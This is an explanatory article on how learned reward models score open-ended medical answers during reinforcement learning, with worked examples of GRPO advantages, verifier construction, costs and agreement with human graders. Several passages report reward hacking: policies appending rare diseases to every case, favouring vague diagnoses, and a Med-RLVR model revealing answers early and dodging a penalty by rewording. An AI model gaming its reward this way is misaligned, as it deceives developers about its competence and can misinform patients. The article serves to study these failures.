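# Learned reward models for open-ended medical answers and their biases

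## How a free-text medical answer is turned into a reward

A learned reward model for medical answers is a language model that grades the free-text answers of another language model, called the policy, during training. In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a question, a scorer returns a number (the reward), and the training software adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Doctors would probably score answers well, but the policy writes new answers throughout training, and each one needs a score before the policy can learn from it. Qiu, Ting and colleagues (2025) rule out expert marking in *Training Medical QA Models Based on Mixed Rewards* because it costs too much and does not scale. The reward therefore comes from software, and the policy learns from incorrect scores as readily as from correct ones.

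### One training step

Qiu and colleagues discuss a question about the first step in managing a patient with congestive heart failure, type 2 diabetes, an altered mental status and a serum glucose of 500 mg/dL. The reference answer, also called the ground truth, is the answer counted as correct in the training data. Here it is "IV NS" (intravenous normal saline).

The policy writes several answers to this question, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Suppose it writes four: "Administer intravenous normal saline", "Start IV dextrose-containing fluids", "Give subcutaneous insulin" and "Start oral metformin", and a perfect scorer gives the saline answer 1 and the other three 0. The saline answer scores above the average of 0.25 and the others score below it, so the software changes the policy's parameters to make the saline answer a little more probable and the others a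 little less. The software repeats this process many thousands of times with other questions.

This procedure is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, and it comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. The size of each push is a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the saline answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Tanna and Jindal (2026) sample groups of four answers per question in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, while Qiu and colleagues sample 16 and the DeepSeekMath team sampled 64.

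If all answers in a group receive the same reward, the formula gives each an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO that Qiu and colleagues adopted, discards such groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups whose rewards differ. The formula also divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. A small difference in score can therefore move the policy as much as a large one, provided that it is the only difference in the group.

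An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each answer's reward with a predicted reward instead of a group average. A separate network, the value model, learns to make this prediction. PPO also limits how far a single update can shift the policy. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained their medical model this way in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*. GRPO keeps the limit on updates but drops the value model, which is usually about as large as the policy and takes up a lot of memory.

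Many recipes also include a KL penalty (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). It is a deduction that grows as the policy drifts away from the model it started as. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, subtract the following from each normalised reward:

β × log(probability of the answer now / probability of the answer under the starting model)

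The penalty coefficient β is set to 0.01, so if training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was, the deduction is 0.01 × ln 10, or about 0.023. *DeepSeekMath* describes the penalty as the standard guard against over-optimising a reward model, where the score keeps rising long after the answers have stopped improving.

Some newer recipes omit the penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. That argument concerned mathematics, where a rule checks the final answer and there is no learned reward model to guard against. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless list the penalty as switched off in their medical training settings.

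### Why free text is hard to score

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score. A short program searches the policy's output for an option letter, compares it with the correct letter and returns 1 or 0. Qiu and colleagues use this method for their multiple-choice questions, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The program can fail to find a letter. Qiu and colleagues had difficulty extracting a valid option within 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) when they tested a DeepSeek model that writes very long responses.

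On a multiple-choice question with four options, a policy that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and each correct guess earns full reward. Chen and colleagues dropped the options partly because guessing was so easy. They took medical exam questions, removed those without a unique correct answer, and had GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, rewrite the rest as open questions, each with one short reference answer.

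DAPO used a language model to rewrite mathematics problems so that every answer became an integer, which a program can check without error, but this does not work for diagnoses, which have no integer form. Even in mathematics, such rewriting is often necessary. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematical exam problems they analysed have a single numerical answer that a rule can verify, and the share falls to 45.4% for questions drawn from many subjects.

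Medical language makes scoring harder because a scorer has to treat some phrases that share no words as equivalent, and also distinguish phrases that differ in only one word. "Heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" mean the same thing. "Heparin" and "warfarin" are both anticoagulants and would fit into the same sentence, but Tanna and Jindal count naming one where the other is correct as a clinical error.

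### Scoring by shared words

The cheapest scorer for free text counts words. A string-overlap reward is any score computed from the words that the answer and the reference have in common. The strictest version, exact match, asks for the reference wording itself. A more forgiving one is Jaccard similarity, which treats each text as a set of words and divides the number of words in both sets by the number of words in either:

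J = (words in both) / (words in at least one)

The score runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical sets of words). In a good case from Qiu and colleagues, the policy's answer is "Sensitivity and Specificity will both increase" and the reference answer is "Both Sensitivity and Specificity increase". The texts share five words and only "will" is extra, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83.

Scoring by word overlap can rank a wrong answer above a correct one. One question describes a woman with pigmented lips, intestinal polyps and a family history of the same condition. The policy correctly answers "Peutz-Jeghers syndrome", but the reference misspells it as "Peutz-Jegher syndrome". The two texts share only "syndrome" out of three distinct words, so the score is 1/3, or 0.33. By the same calculation, "type 1 diabetes" scores 0.5 against the reference "type 2 diabetes", because two of the four distinct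 words match.

Synonyms score even lower than misspellings. "Administer intravenous normal saline" has no word in common with "IV NS" and scores 0. If Jaccard similarity replaces the perfect scorer in the group of four answers above, the insulin and metformin answers also score 0. But "Start IV dextrose-containing fluids" scores 0.2, because it shares "IV" with the reference, one of the five distinct words in the two answers. It is the only answer above the average, so it receives the full advantage of +1.73, while the correct answer receives −0.58. Dextrose is a sugar, and this patient's blood sugar is already far too high. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether such an answer deserves partial credit for choosing intravenous fluid, but either way it doesn't deserve more than the saline answer.

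That example covers one question in one training step, and a policy learns from thousands. Qiu and colleagues report that their policy still answered "Administer intravenous normal saline" to this question after training on a mixture of multiple-choice and free-text questions, with the free-text answers scored by Jaccard similarity. They also tried converting scores below 0.6 to 0 and all others to 1. Such a cut-off removes the undeserved half mark for type 1 diabetes and also the third of a mark for Peutz-Jeghers syndrome.

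A medical dictionary can correct some of the errors that come from comparing words. Tanna and Jindal look up the medical terms in both texts in the Unified Medical Language System, a vocabulary that gives all synonyms of a concept one identifier, and then measure the overlap of identifiers instead of words. "Heart attack" and "MI" then match, while heparin and warfarin do not. On a labelled clinical sample, 78% of the concepts that the lookup software assigned were right, and it found 67% of those present. Tanna and Jindal concede that an answer with all the right concepts in a senseless order still scores well, because the method only counts concepts.

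### Scoring with a model

Developers can instead have a language model grade the answer. They do this in three ways, which differ in what the grader receives and what it has learned beforehand. The table compares them with string overlap.

| Scorer | What it receives | What it returns | Task-specific training |
|---|---|---|---|
| String-overlap reward | Answer, reference answer | A number from 0 to 1 | None |
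| Preference reward model | Question, answer | A number for comparing answers to the same question | Pairs of answers, one judged better |
| Reference-based reward model | Question, answer, reference answer | Yes or no, or a probability | Question, answer and reference, with a label for correctness |
| Prompted judge | Answer, usually with the reference, the question or both | A verdict or a score | None, only written instructions |

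A preference reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same question, each pair labeled with which answer is better, and it learns to give the better one a higher score. Because it is not given a reference answer, the model must already contain whatever medical knowledge the grading requires. Tanna and Jindal doubt that the usual training pairs supply this knowledge. A correct clinical answer and a dangerous one may differ by a single drug name, and pairing the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one does not teach the model that distinction.

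When a reference answer is available, the reward model can compare two texts instead of relying on its own medical knowledge. A reference-based reward model, which many papers call a verifier, learns this comparison from labelled examples. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned one with 8 billion parameters on 20,000 scored answers, and Su and colleagues built another, RM-7B. RM-7B receives the question, the last step of the policy's answer and the reference, and outputs YES or NO. The reward can be either the verdict itself, as 1 or 0, or a soft score based on the verdict's probability, so a YES with probability 0.7 gives 0.7 and a NO with probability 0.9 gives 0.1. Because RM-7B receives only the last step of the answer, a faulty argument that ends in the right diagnosis gets the same reward as a sound one.

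A prompted judge is a general language model that grades on written instructions alone. *CURE-Med* (2026), which covers medical reasoning in several languages, gives GPT-4.1 the question, the answer and the reference, and GPT-4.1 returns a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit allowed. Chen and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge for HuatuoGPT-o1 itself, giving it only the response and the reference and asking for "True" or "False". The reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an incorrect one, and 0 for a response that skips the required reasoning before the answer.

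All the scorers that use a reference rely on one short text to represent the correct answer. This doesn't work for many medical questions, because a response may be partly right, or right but incomplete. For these questions, *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric, a list of separate criteria for marking the answer to one question.

### What can go wrong

A false positive is a wrong answer that the scorer marks as correct. Tanna and Jindal give the example of "penicillin G" in place of "ceftriaxone", an antibiotic for meningitis. Their prompted judge, which worked without the reference, could not tell the substitution from a correct response. A false negative is a correct answer that the scorer marks as wrong. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a man with jaundice, movement symptoms and Kayser-Fleischer rings (copper deposits at the edge of the cornea) needs penicillamine.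 The policy answers "Penicillamine", but the Jaccard score is 0 because the reference is misspelt "Pencillamine".

Errors like these do the most harm when they follow a pattern that the policy can learn, and answer length is an easy one. Length bias is a tendency to score an answer by its length, independent of its quality. Suppose all four answers in a group correctly name Peutz-Jeghers syndrome, but one adds an unrequested paragraph on polyps. A scorer with a slight bias towards length might return 0.97 for the long answer and 0.96 for each of the others. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the long answer receives an advantage of +1.73, the same as a single correct answer would receive among three wrong ones.

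The bias can also favour brevity. Jaccard similarity penalises longer answers because every extra word enlarges the denominator. For example, a correct two-word diagnosis in a sentence of ten different words scores 0.2. Su and colleagues suspect that these extra words explain why Jaccard rewards did worse in their experiments than simply checking whether the answer contains the reference.

Reward hacking is a rise in the reward without a matching rise in what the reward was meant to measure. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports two medical forms of it. Policies appended rare diseases to every case to collect points, and the verifier favoured diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases.

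Models can also game the reward on multiple-choice questions. *Med-RLVR* (2025) trained a small model on such questions, and the model was supposed to reason before answering. At one stage of training, it began to open its reasoning with the answer, such as "The correct answer is C", and its reasoning became much shorter. The researchers added a penalty for this, but the model kept revealing the answer early with different wording.

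## How the reward models are built and what they cost

To train a reference-based reward model, developers need questions with reference answers, sample answers to those questions, and a verdict on each sample answer. They can take the questions from existing exams and the sample answers from a language model. The verdicts usually come from a larger language model, and people check only a small fraction of them.

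### From exam questions to reference answers

Only an expert can write a medical question with one indisputable answer, but medical exams already contain many such questions. Chen and colleagues built HuatuoGPT-o1 from 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions in the training sets of two public collections, MedQA-USMLE and MedMCQA. They describe the model as the first to use a medical verifier for complex reasoning.

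Chen and colleagues kept about 40,000 of these questions, roughly one in five. They first removed every question that three small open models all answered correctly, along with short questions, questions that asked for the incorrect option, and questions with several correct answers. GPT-4o then screened the rest and rejected some as too simple, ambiguous or impossible to rewrite without options.

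GPT-4o rewrote these as open questions. One describes a 51-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, an irregular heart rhythm and an enlarged left ventricle, and asks for the most likely cause of his heart condition. The reference answer is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia".

Removing the options can change what counts as correct. A multiple-choice question about the best next step has one best answer among four, but a doctor who sees no options might name a fifth answer that is just as good. GPT-4o's ambiguity filter was meant to catch such cases. Chen and colleagues describe no expert check of the rewritten questions, so any that the filter missed may still be in the dataset, with a reference answer that is only one of several correct ones.

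Half of the 40,000 questions went to ordinary fine-tuning and half to reinforcement learning. The training data also included 4,000 questions in their original multiple-choice form and 5,000 non-medical questions.

Su and colleagues built RM-7B in a similar way, but only a small part of their material is medical. They used ExamQA, which has 638,000 college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including basic medicine, clinical medicine and pharmacy. They deleted the wrong options, kept the correct one as the reference answer, and had GPT-4o-mini translate the Chinese text into English. They also used 773,000 school mathematics questions, whose reference answers average between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level, and often mix the result with the reasoning.

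### Where the verdicts come from

GPT-4o was also the verifier for HuatuoGPT-o1, and its verdicts had two uses.

The verifier's first use was to select reasoning for the policy to imitate. GPT-4o reasoned through a question, and the verifier checked its answer. If the verifier rejected the answer, the software picked one of four strategies at random (backtracking, exploring a new path, verifying or correcting) and had GPT-4o continue. It allowed three rounds of revision per attempt and three attempts per question, and discarded the question if every attempt failed. GPT-4o then rewrote each successful attempt as a continuous train of thought, which became a fine-tuning example.

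When the verifier rejects an answer, the retry prompt states that someone has "manually reviewed" the reasoning and found the conclusion false, although only the verifier has checked it. The prompt also requires GPT-4o's own check to agree. If the verifier rejected a correct answer because of its wording, GPT-4o has to argue against that answer, and the argument can end up in the fine-tuning data.

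The second use was as the reward in reinforcement learning. An incorrect answer still receives 0.1, which gives the policy a small incentive to keep reasoning before it answers, even on questions it cannot yet solve. A false negative lowers a correct answer's reward by 0.9.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model could replace GPT-4o. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 20,000 scored samples and report accuracy above 90%. They do not say who or what scored the samples, though it was probably GPT-4o.

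The group released a different verifier. Its model card, published under the group's name FreedomIntelligence, describes a classifier with 3.2 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.2 3B. The classifier receives the response and the reference answer and returns only the probabilities of "false" and "true". The example code accepts the response if "true" exceeds 0.5. The instructions also cover responses that fail to select the correct option, which suits a training set that includes multiple-choice questions. FreedomIntelligence also offers a version for English and Chinese, built on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

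The card gives neither an accuracy nor the number of training labels. The figure of more than 90% is for the 8B model, and nothing published with the 3B model shows that it does as well. This matters to anyone who reuses the code, because the example training script from Chen and colleagues uses the 3B model as its reward model.

Su and colleagues explain in more detail where their labels came from. They drew 20,000 questions from each of their two sources and trained a policy, Qwen2.5-7B, on them by reinforcement learning. The policy wrote four answers to each question, and a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged every answer. Its verdicts were the rewards for that training run, and Su and colleagues saved them. The run produced 40,000 × 4 = 160,000 judged answers, on which they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give the same verdicts. The result is RM-7B. (Their list of settings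 gives a maximum of 1,600,000 samples for this step, which is either a loose upper limit or a misprint.)

This is distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's judgments. The answers came from a policy in training rather than a fixed model, so they changed in quality and format as the policy learned. RM-7B would later have to score the same kind of variation, and Su and colleagues expected that learning from it would make RM-7B more robust. They also kept the 40,000 questions out of their later experiments, so RM-7B never scored answers to a question from its own training data.

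However, only a minority of those questions are medical. Half are school mathematics, and the rest cover dozens of subjects. RM-7B is therefore a general tool for comparing an answer with a reference. Using it in medicine assumes that this ability carries over to drug names and diagnoses.

### From verdict to reward

RM-7B's reward can be binary, 1 for YES and 0 otherwise, or soft. If p(YES) and p(NO) are the probabilities that it assigns to the two verdicts, the soft reward is

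r = p(YES) if the verdict is YES
r = 1 − p(NO) if the verdict is NO
r = 0 if the output is anything else

If the two probabilities add up to 1, then 1 − p(NO) equals p(YES), so the soft reward is p(YES) for either verdict. The binary reward depends on the verdict, which the software samples according to these probabilities. An answer with p(YES) = 0.7 earns a binary reward of 1 about 70% of the time and 0 the rest of the time. The average is 0.7, the same as the soft reward, so the soft version removes the sampling noise without changing the expected reward.

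The soft reward also distinguishes between answers that receive the same binary reward. If RM-7B returns YES for two answers, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, both receive a binary reward of 1, but their soft rewards differ by 0.4. This difference is useful when the probability reflects how well an answer matches the reference, but it can do harm when the probability reflects something irrelevant, such as style or length, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. Su and colleagues reduce this risk by normalising rewards over the whole batch, where clearly wrong answers usually keep the standard deviation large.

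RM-7B receives only the last non-empty line of an answer, so it has less text to process, and a policy cannot raise its score by padding the earlier lines. But the policy must put its conclusion on that last line. If it gives the correct diagnosis and then adds a final line advising the patient to see a doctor if symptoms persist, RM-7B receives only the advice. Its instructions require NO when the final step is unclear or incomplete, so the correct diagnosis would receive no reward, and training would push the policy to drop the advice or move it earlier.

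### Preference pairs and tied answers

A preference reward model needs comparisons between responses rather than reference answers. In *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) built an early large collection of these comparisons for medicine. They selected about 100,000 medical questions and instructions and collected responses to each from eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and their own 8B medical model. GPT-4 then scored and ranked the responses.

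Eight responses per instruction form 28 possible pairs, so 100,000 instructions could yield 2.8 million pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model only on pairs whose responses GPT-4 had scored differently, about 1.8 million. By this arithmetic, GPT-4 gave both responses the same score in roughly a third of the pairs.

Human experts also find it hard to choose the better answer in many pairs. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba trained a medical model using several reward models, including one for factual correctness. Experts compared two responses to the same question to choose the more accurate one, but in up to half of the pairs they found no significant difference in correctness.

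The usual way to train on such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(win) is the score of the better response and r(lose) that of the worse one, the training loss is

loss = −log σ(r(win) − r(lose))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. When the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the better response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the better response's score up relative to the other.

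A tied pair has no better response and does not fit this formula, so developers usually discard it. This is wasteful when an expert has already spent time on the pair. It also leaves the reward model with mostly easy comparisons and little practice on close ones. Xu and colleagues instead added a second loss for ties, intended to make the reward model give both responses nearly the same score. With d for the size of the difference between the two scores, the loss that they print is

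tie loss = −log σ(d)

This formula does the opposite of what they intend. The table compares it with a version in which d has a minus sign.

| Score difference d between tied responses | Printed loss, −log σ(d) | With a minus sign, −log σ(−d) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The printed loss is highest when the two scores are equal and falls as they move apart, so training on it would separate responses that experts judged equally correct. With the minus sign, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. Xu and colleagues multiply the tie loss by a weight λ before adding it to the main loss. A negative λ would also correct the direction, but they do not mention one. They state elsewhere in the paper that the difference should approach zero, so the formula is probably a misprint, although only their code could confirm this. Anyone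 implementing the method from the paper would need to reverse the sign.

Xu and colleagues report that the tie loss raised the reward model's accuracy by one or two percentage points. For conversations with several turns, adding about 500 tied pairs to 3,500 other pairs improved the reward model, but adding 1,000 made it worse than adding none. The researchers suggest that too many ties dilute what the model learns from clear preferences.

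### The cost of reference answers

The table summarises the labels behind each reward model.

| Reward model | Training labels | Source of the labels | Needs a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 verifier, 8B | 20,000 scored answers | Not stated, probably GPT-4o | Yes |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 verifier, 3B (released) | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| RM-7B | 160,000 judged answers | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Yes |
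| UltraMedical reward model | About 1.8 million pairs, plus general data | GPT-4 for the medical pairs | No |
| Quark correctness model | Number not stated | Medical experts, plus pairs made by language models | No |

Reference answers are cheap when exams supply them. Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4o to filter and rewrite questions, and Su and colleagues paid for GPT-4o-mini to translate them, but neither team had to commission new questions from doctors. However, exam material favours questions with a single short answer, which few patients ask.

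Questions that don't come from exams need a reference answer written for them. Xu and colleagues automate this for the part of their system that marks answers against rubrics. They collect answers to a simple question from several strong models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and build the reference from the points on which the models agree. If the models disagree too much, the software searches medical databases and writes a reference from the evidence. This process takes far more computing per question than copying an exam answer. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than an expert's answer, because models trained on similar texts can make the same mistake.

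### The cost of judgments

Expert judgments are the most expensive labels. Xu and colleagues call preference labels for medical answers prohibitively expensive because the annotators need medical qualifications, but they give no figure. Discarding ties raises the cost further. If half of the pairs end in a tie, each usable comparison costs as much as having experts judge two pairs.

Judgments from language models cost much less. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of the whole UltraMedical collection at about $20,000, mainly for calls to OpenAI's models. That sum covers writing new questions and answers as well as ranking about 800,000 responses, so the ranking cost at most about 2.5 cents per response. Three experts checked only the 1,000 pairs set aside for testing.

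Su and colleagues do not report the computing time behind RM-7B, but a rough estimate is possible. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, and about six when it is also learning from the token. I assume that each of the 160,000 judgments involved 400 tokens of instructions, question, reference and answer. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, has a theoretical maximum of 312 trillion operations per second and perhaps achieves 40% of that, or 125 trillion, in practice. The 72B model's judgments would then have taken the equivalent of about 20 hours on one chip, and fine-tuning the 7B model on them about 6 hours. The estimate excludes the policy's own training, which produced the answers.

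Judging 160,000 answers by hand would instead have taken one person almost 2,700 hours at one minute per answer, well over a year of full-time work. Su and colleagues also compare their approach with the Kimi k1.5 developers' earlier reward model for mathematics, which needed about 800,000 training examples for that one subject.

### The cost of scoring during training

Developers pay for reference answers and training labels once, but they pay for scoring at every training step. If a step has 96 questions with 16 answers each (the group size that Qiu and colleagues used), the scorer has to process 1,536 answers. The following figures are estimates based on the rule of thumb and chip speed above.

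If each answer has 500 tokens, the scorer reads 768,000 tokens. A 7B model performs about 14 billion operations per token, or 1.1 × 10^16 in total. That takes about 86 seconds on one A100, or 11 seconds on eight. The instructions, question and reference might add another 300 tokens per answer, raising the time on eight A100s to about 17 seconds. A scorer that receives only the last line of each answer avoids most of the 500 tokens but still processes the other 300.

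The size of the scorer matters more than these details. A 72B model would need almost two minutes on the same eight chips to score the 500-token answers alone. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up about 144 gigabytes of memory, more than a single A100 can hold. A 7B model would take up 14 gigabytes, and the released 3B verifier about 6.

A 7B scorer adds only roughly a quarter to the arithmetic of a training step with a 7B policy. Scoring the answers takes about as many operations as generating them, and training the policy on them takes about three times as many. The scorer's share of the elapsed time is probably smaller, because the policy generates its answers one token at a time, which uses the chips less efficiently than reading a finished text. A 72B scorer would perform more than twice as many operations as the 7B policy does in generation and training combined.

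These figures apply to scorers that return a result immediately, as RM-7B and the 3B classifier do. A prompted judge that writes out its reasoning first takes longer because it has to generate text for every answer. Xu and colleagues faced this problem with their rubrics, which contain many criteria per question. They distilled the marking into an 8B model and ran parts of each rubric in parallel, which brought the time per scoring request below 200 milliseconds. At that speed, scoring 1,536 answers one after another would still take about five minutes, so a training system has to process many at once.

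The script that Chen and colleagues published uses a smaller setup, training an 8B policy on eight A100s with the 3B verifier as the reward model and another 3B model as PPO's value model. A full run scores 20,000 answers, 128 per update, over about 156 updates. By the same estimate, scoring them all would take the verifier only about 22 minutes on one chip, even if every answer reached the maximum length of 1,300 tokens.

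Distillation saves computing only if developers reuse the small model enough. Su and colleagues trained RM-7B on 160,000 judgments from the 72B model. One of their main training runs uses 30,000 questions with four answers each, so it needs 120,000 scores. For that run alone, using the 72B model directly would have taken less computing. But they did many runs, including one that needed 400,000 scores for 100,000 questions, and other developers can now use RM-7B without repeating the distillation.

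### What the small model inherits from its teacher

A small model trained on a teacher's verdicts learns the teacher's systematic mistakes but mostly not its random ones. If the teacher sometimes misjudges an answer at random, correct labels on similar answers outweigh the error. But if it rejects every answer that gives a brand name where the reference gives the generic name, the labels are consistent, so the small model learns to reject those answers too, and more labels from the same teacher reinforce the mistake.

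Some systematic errors come from the teacher's instructions. The prompt for Qwen2.5-72B requires the answer and the reference to "match exactly" and treats ambiguous answers as wrong. A teacher that follows this strictly will reject some correct paraphrases, and RM-7B will learn to reject them too. GPT-4o's prompt for HuatuoGPT-o1 omits the question, and the released 3B verifier also receives only the response and the reference. If the reference is "penicillamine" and the policy answers "a copper-binding drug", neither model has enough information to judge the answer, because the right verdict depends on whether the question asked for a specific drug or a type of treatment.

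Other errors come from the teacher's preferences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may favour its own responses, and two of the eight models in their comparison were OpenAI's. They used a newer version of GPT-4 for the ranking, but it may still prefer a similar style. They also broke ties for first place in GPT-4's favour for methods that need a single preferred response per question. The experts who checked the test pairs kept 777 and disagreed with GPT-4's preference in 163 of them. The training pairs were not checked this way, so similar errors probably remain there.

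Errors in the reference answers, such as misspellings or outdated information, carry through to the teacher's verdicts, the small model trained on those verdicts, and the policy. A better scorer can allow for a misspelling, but it cannot correct a reference that names the wrong drug, because its task is to compare the answer with the reference.

Inherited errors are especially hard to detect when the model that labeled the reward model's training data also evaluates the final policy. Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both to label the training data for RM-7B and to evaluate the policies trained with RM-7B. If the 72B model wrongly accepts a kind of answer, RM-7B learns to reward it, the policy learns to produce it, and the evaluation counts it as correct. They compared the 72B model's verdicts with GPT-4o's and found close agreement, which makes an error peculiar to Qwen less likely.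 But both models can make the same mistake, and only a check by people with medical knowledge would expose it.

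## How well their scores agree with human judgment

Developers test a reward model by comparing its verdicts with people's verdicts on a fixed set of answers. The published tests of HuatuoGPT-o1's verifiers and RM-7B mention no doctors among the human checkers. Medical experts have tested other scorers on longer answers and found much weaker agreement.

### Hand checks of short answers

Chen and colleagues checked GPT-4o's verdicts by hand, using samples from both stages of HuatuoGPT-o1's training. GPT-4o was right in 96.5% of cases in stage 1, where its verdicts were used to select reasoning for the policy to imitate, and in 94.5% in stage 2, where they served as the reward. A program that searched each response for the reference wording was right in 70.5% of cases in stage 1 and 74.5% in stage 2. The fine-tuned 8B verifier was more than 90% accurate.

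The paper gives the sample size as 200. A sample of 100 per stage could not produce half-point percentages, so the group probably checked 200 verdicts from each stage. In stage 2, that means 189 correct verdicts and 11 errors. The usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.945 × 0.055 / 200) ≈ 0.032

or about 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy in stage 2 probably lies between 91% and 98%. The two-point difference between the stages could easily be chance. The gap of at least 20 points between GPT-4o and the string search could not.

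At 94.5% accuracy, about 7 of the 128 answers in an update would get the wrong reward, as would about 1,100 of the 20,000 answers in a full run.

The totals also do not separate false positives from false negatives. Suppose 120 of the 200 answers were correct and 80 were wrong. If all 11 errors were false negatives, GPT-4o rejected 9% of the correct answers. If all 11 were false positives, it rewarded 14% of the wrong answers. Accuracy is 94.5% in both cases, but the policy earns full reward for wrong answers only in the second.

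Chen and colleagues do not say whether the people who checked the verdicts had medical training. Recognizing that "MI" and "heart attack" match takes little expertise, but deciding whether to accept a diagnosis broader than the reference takes more.

### Agreement beyond chance

A poor scorer can have high accuracy when most answers are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B, the starting policy in Su and colleagues' experiments, answered only 15.0% of their multi-subject test questions correctly. A scorer that rejected every answer would be 85% accurate on that set but useless as a reward.

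Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept its usual share of YES and NO verdicts but assigned them at random. The scorer that rejects everything agrees with a perfect grader on 85% of the answers, but its chance agreement is also 85%, so its kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and by a common convention 0.81 or higher counts as "almost perfect".

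Su and colleagues report agreement between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the teacher of RM-7B, and GPT-4o, with a kappa above 0.88 on college-level questions from many subjects and above 0.86 on school mathematics. These figures do not measure the accuracy of RM-7B itself, and no physician or other human grader took part in the comparison.

A kappa of 0.88 leaves more room for disagreement than the label "almost perfect" suggests. If each model accepts 15 of every 100 answers, they disagree on about 3, which is a sizeable share of the answers that would earn a reward. Su and colleagues also took a majority vote over several verdicts from the 72B model, and the number of votes made little difference. The remaining disagreements are therefore probably consistent differences in grading rather than random errors.

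Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, later compared RM-7B's own judgments with human ones. They collected 2,500 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, split equally among five question sets, and judged 500 of them by hand. They also ran RM-7B on VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard, two public, human-labeled tests for reference-based scorers. The table includes General-Verifier, a reference-based reward model from another group.

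| Scorer | Kappa with people | Kappa with GPT-4o | VerifyBench accuracy | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (RM-7B before fine-tuning) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (RM-7B's teacher) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 94.3% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | – | 94.2% | 84.3% |
| General-Verifier | 0.70 | 0.72 | 67.7% | 50.2% |

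Fine-tuning on the teacher's verdicts raised the 7B model's agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.91, about the level of the teacher and GPT-4o. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to compare answers with references. But General-Verifier was also trained for this task, and it did worse than the untuned 7B model on every measure. On the harder test, RM-7B misjudged more than one answer in six, and fine-tuning had improved it by only 2.3 points.

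The human judges were the researchers themselves, who have doctoral-level backgrounds in computer science or statistics and settled each label by majority vote. Three of the five question sets are mathematical. Only about 100 of the 500 answers came from the multi-subject exam collection, and only some of those concern medicine. The kappa of 0.91 therefore mainly measures agreement on mathematics and general reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also found that RM-7B sometimes rewarded answers with no content.

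### Choosing the better of two answers

Preference reward models need a different test because their scores are meaningful only when compared with each other. The tester gives the model pairs of answers to the same question and counts how often the better answer gets the higher score. Random guessing would be right half the time.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues built an early medical test of this kind from the 777 pairs in their UltraMedical data that were checked by experts, who had at least three years of biomedical research experience. The table compares their 8B reward model with four general ones. The "length" pairs limit how much a model can gain by judging length alone, and the "human" pairs are those in which the experts overruled GPT-4.

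| Type of pair | Number | UltraMedical reward model | Four general reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 238 | 94.1% | 89.5–95.8% |
| Hard | 196 | 73.5% | 70.4–74.0% |
| Length | 180 | 77.2% | 66.7–70.6% |
| Human | 163 | 77.3% | 69.3–74.9% |

The UltraMedical model averages 80.5% over the four types, and the best general model averages 78.5%. Medical training data made no clear difference on the hard pairs, where one general model did slightly better.

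The "human" pairs help show how much a small model inherits from its teacher, here GPT-4. The UltraMedical reward model agreed with the experts on 126 of these pairs, but would have scored close to zero if it had copied GPT-4's mistakes. Many of GPT-4's errors were therefore probably random. Over all 777 pairs, the reward model agreed with the experts on 81% and GPT-4 on 79%.

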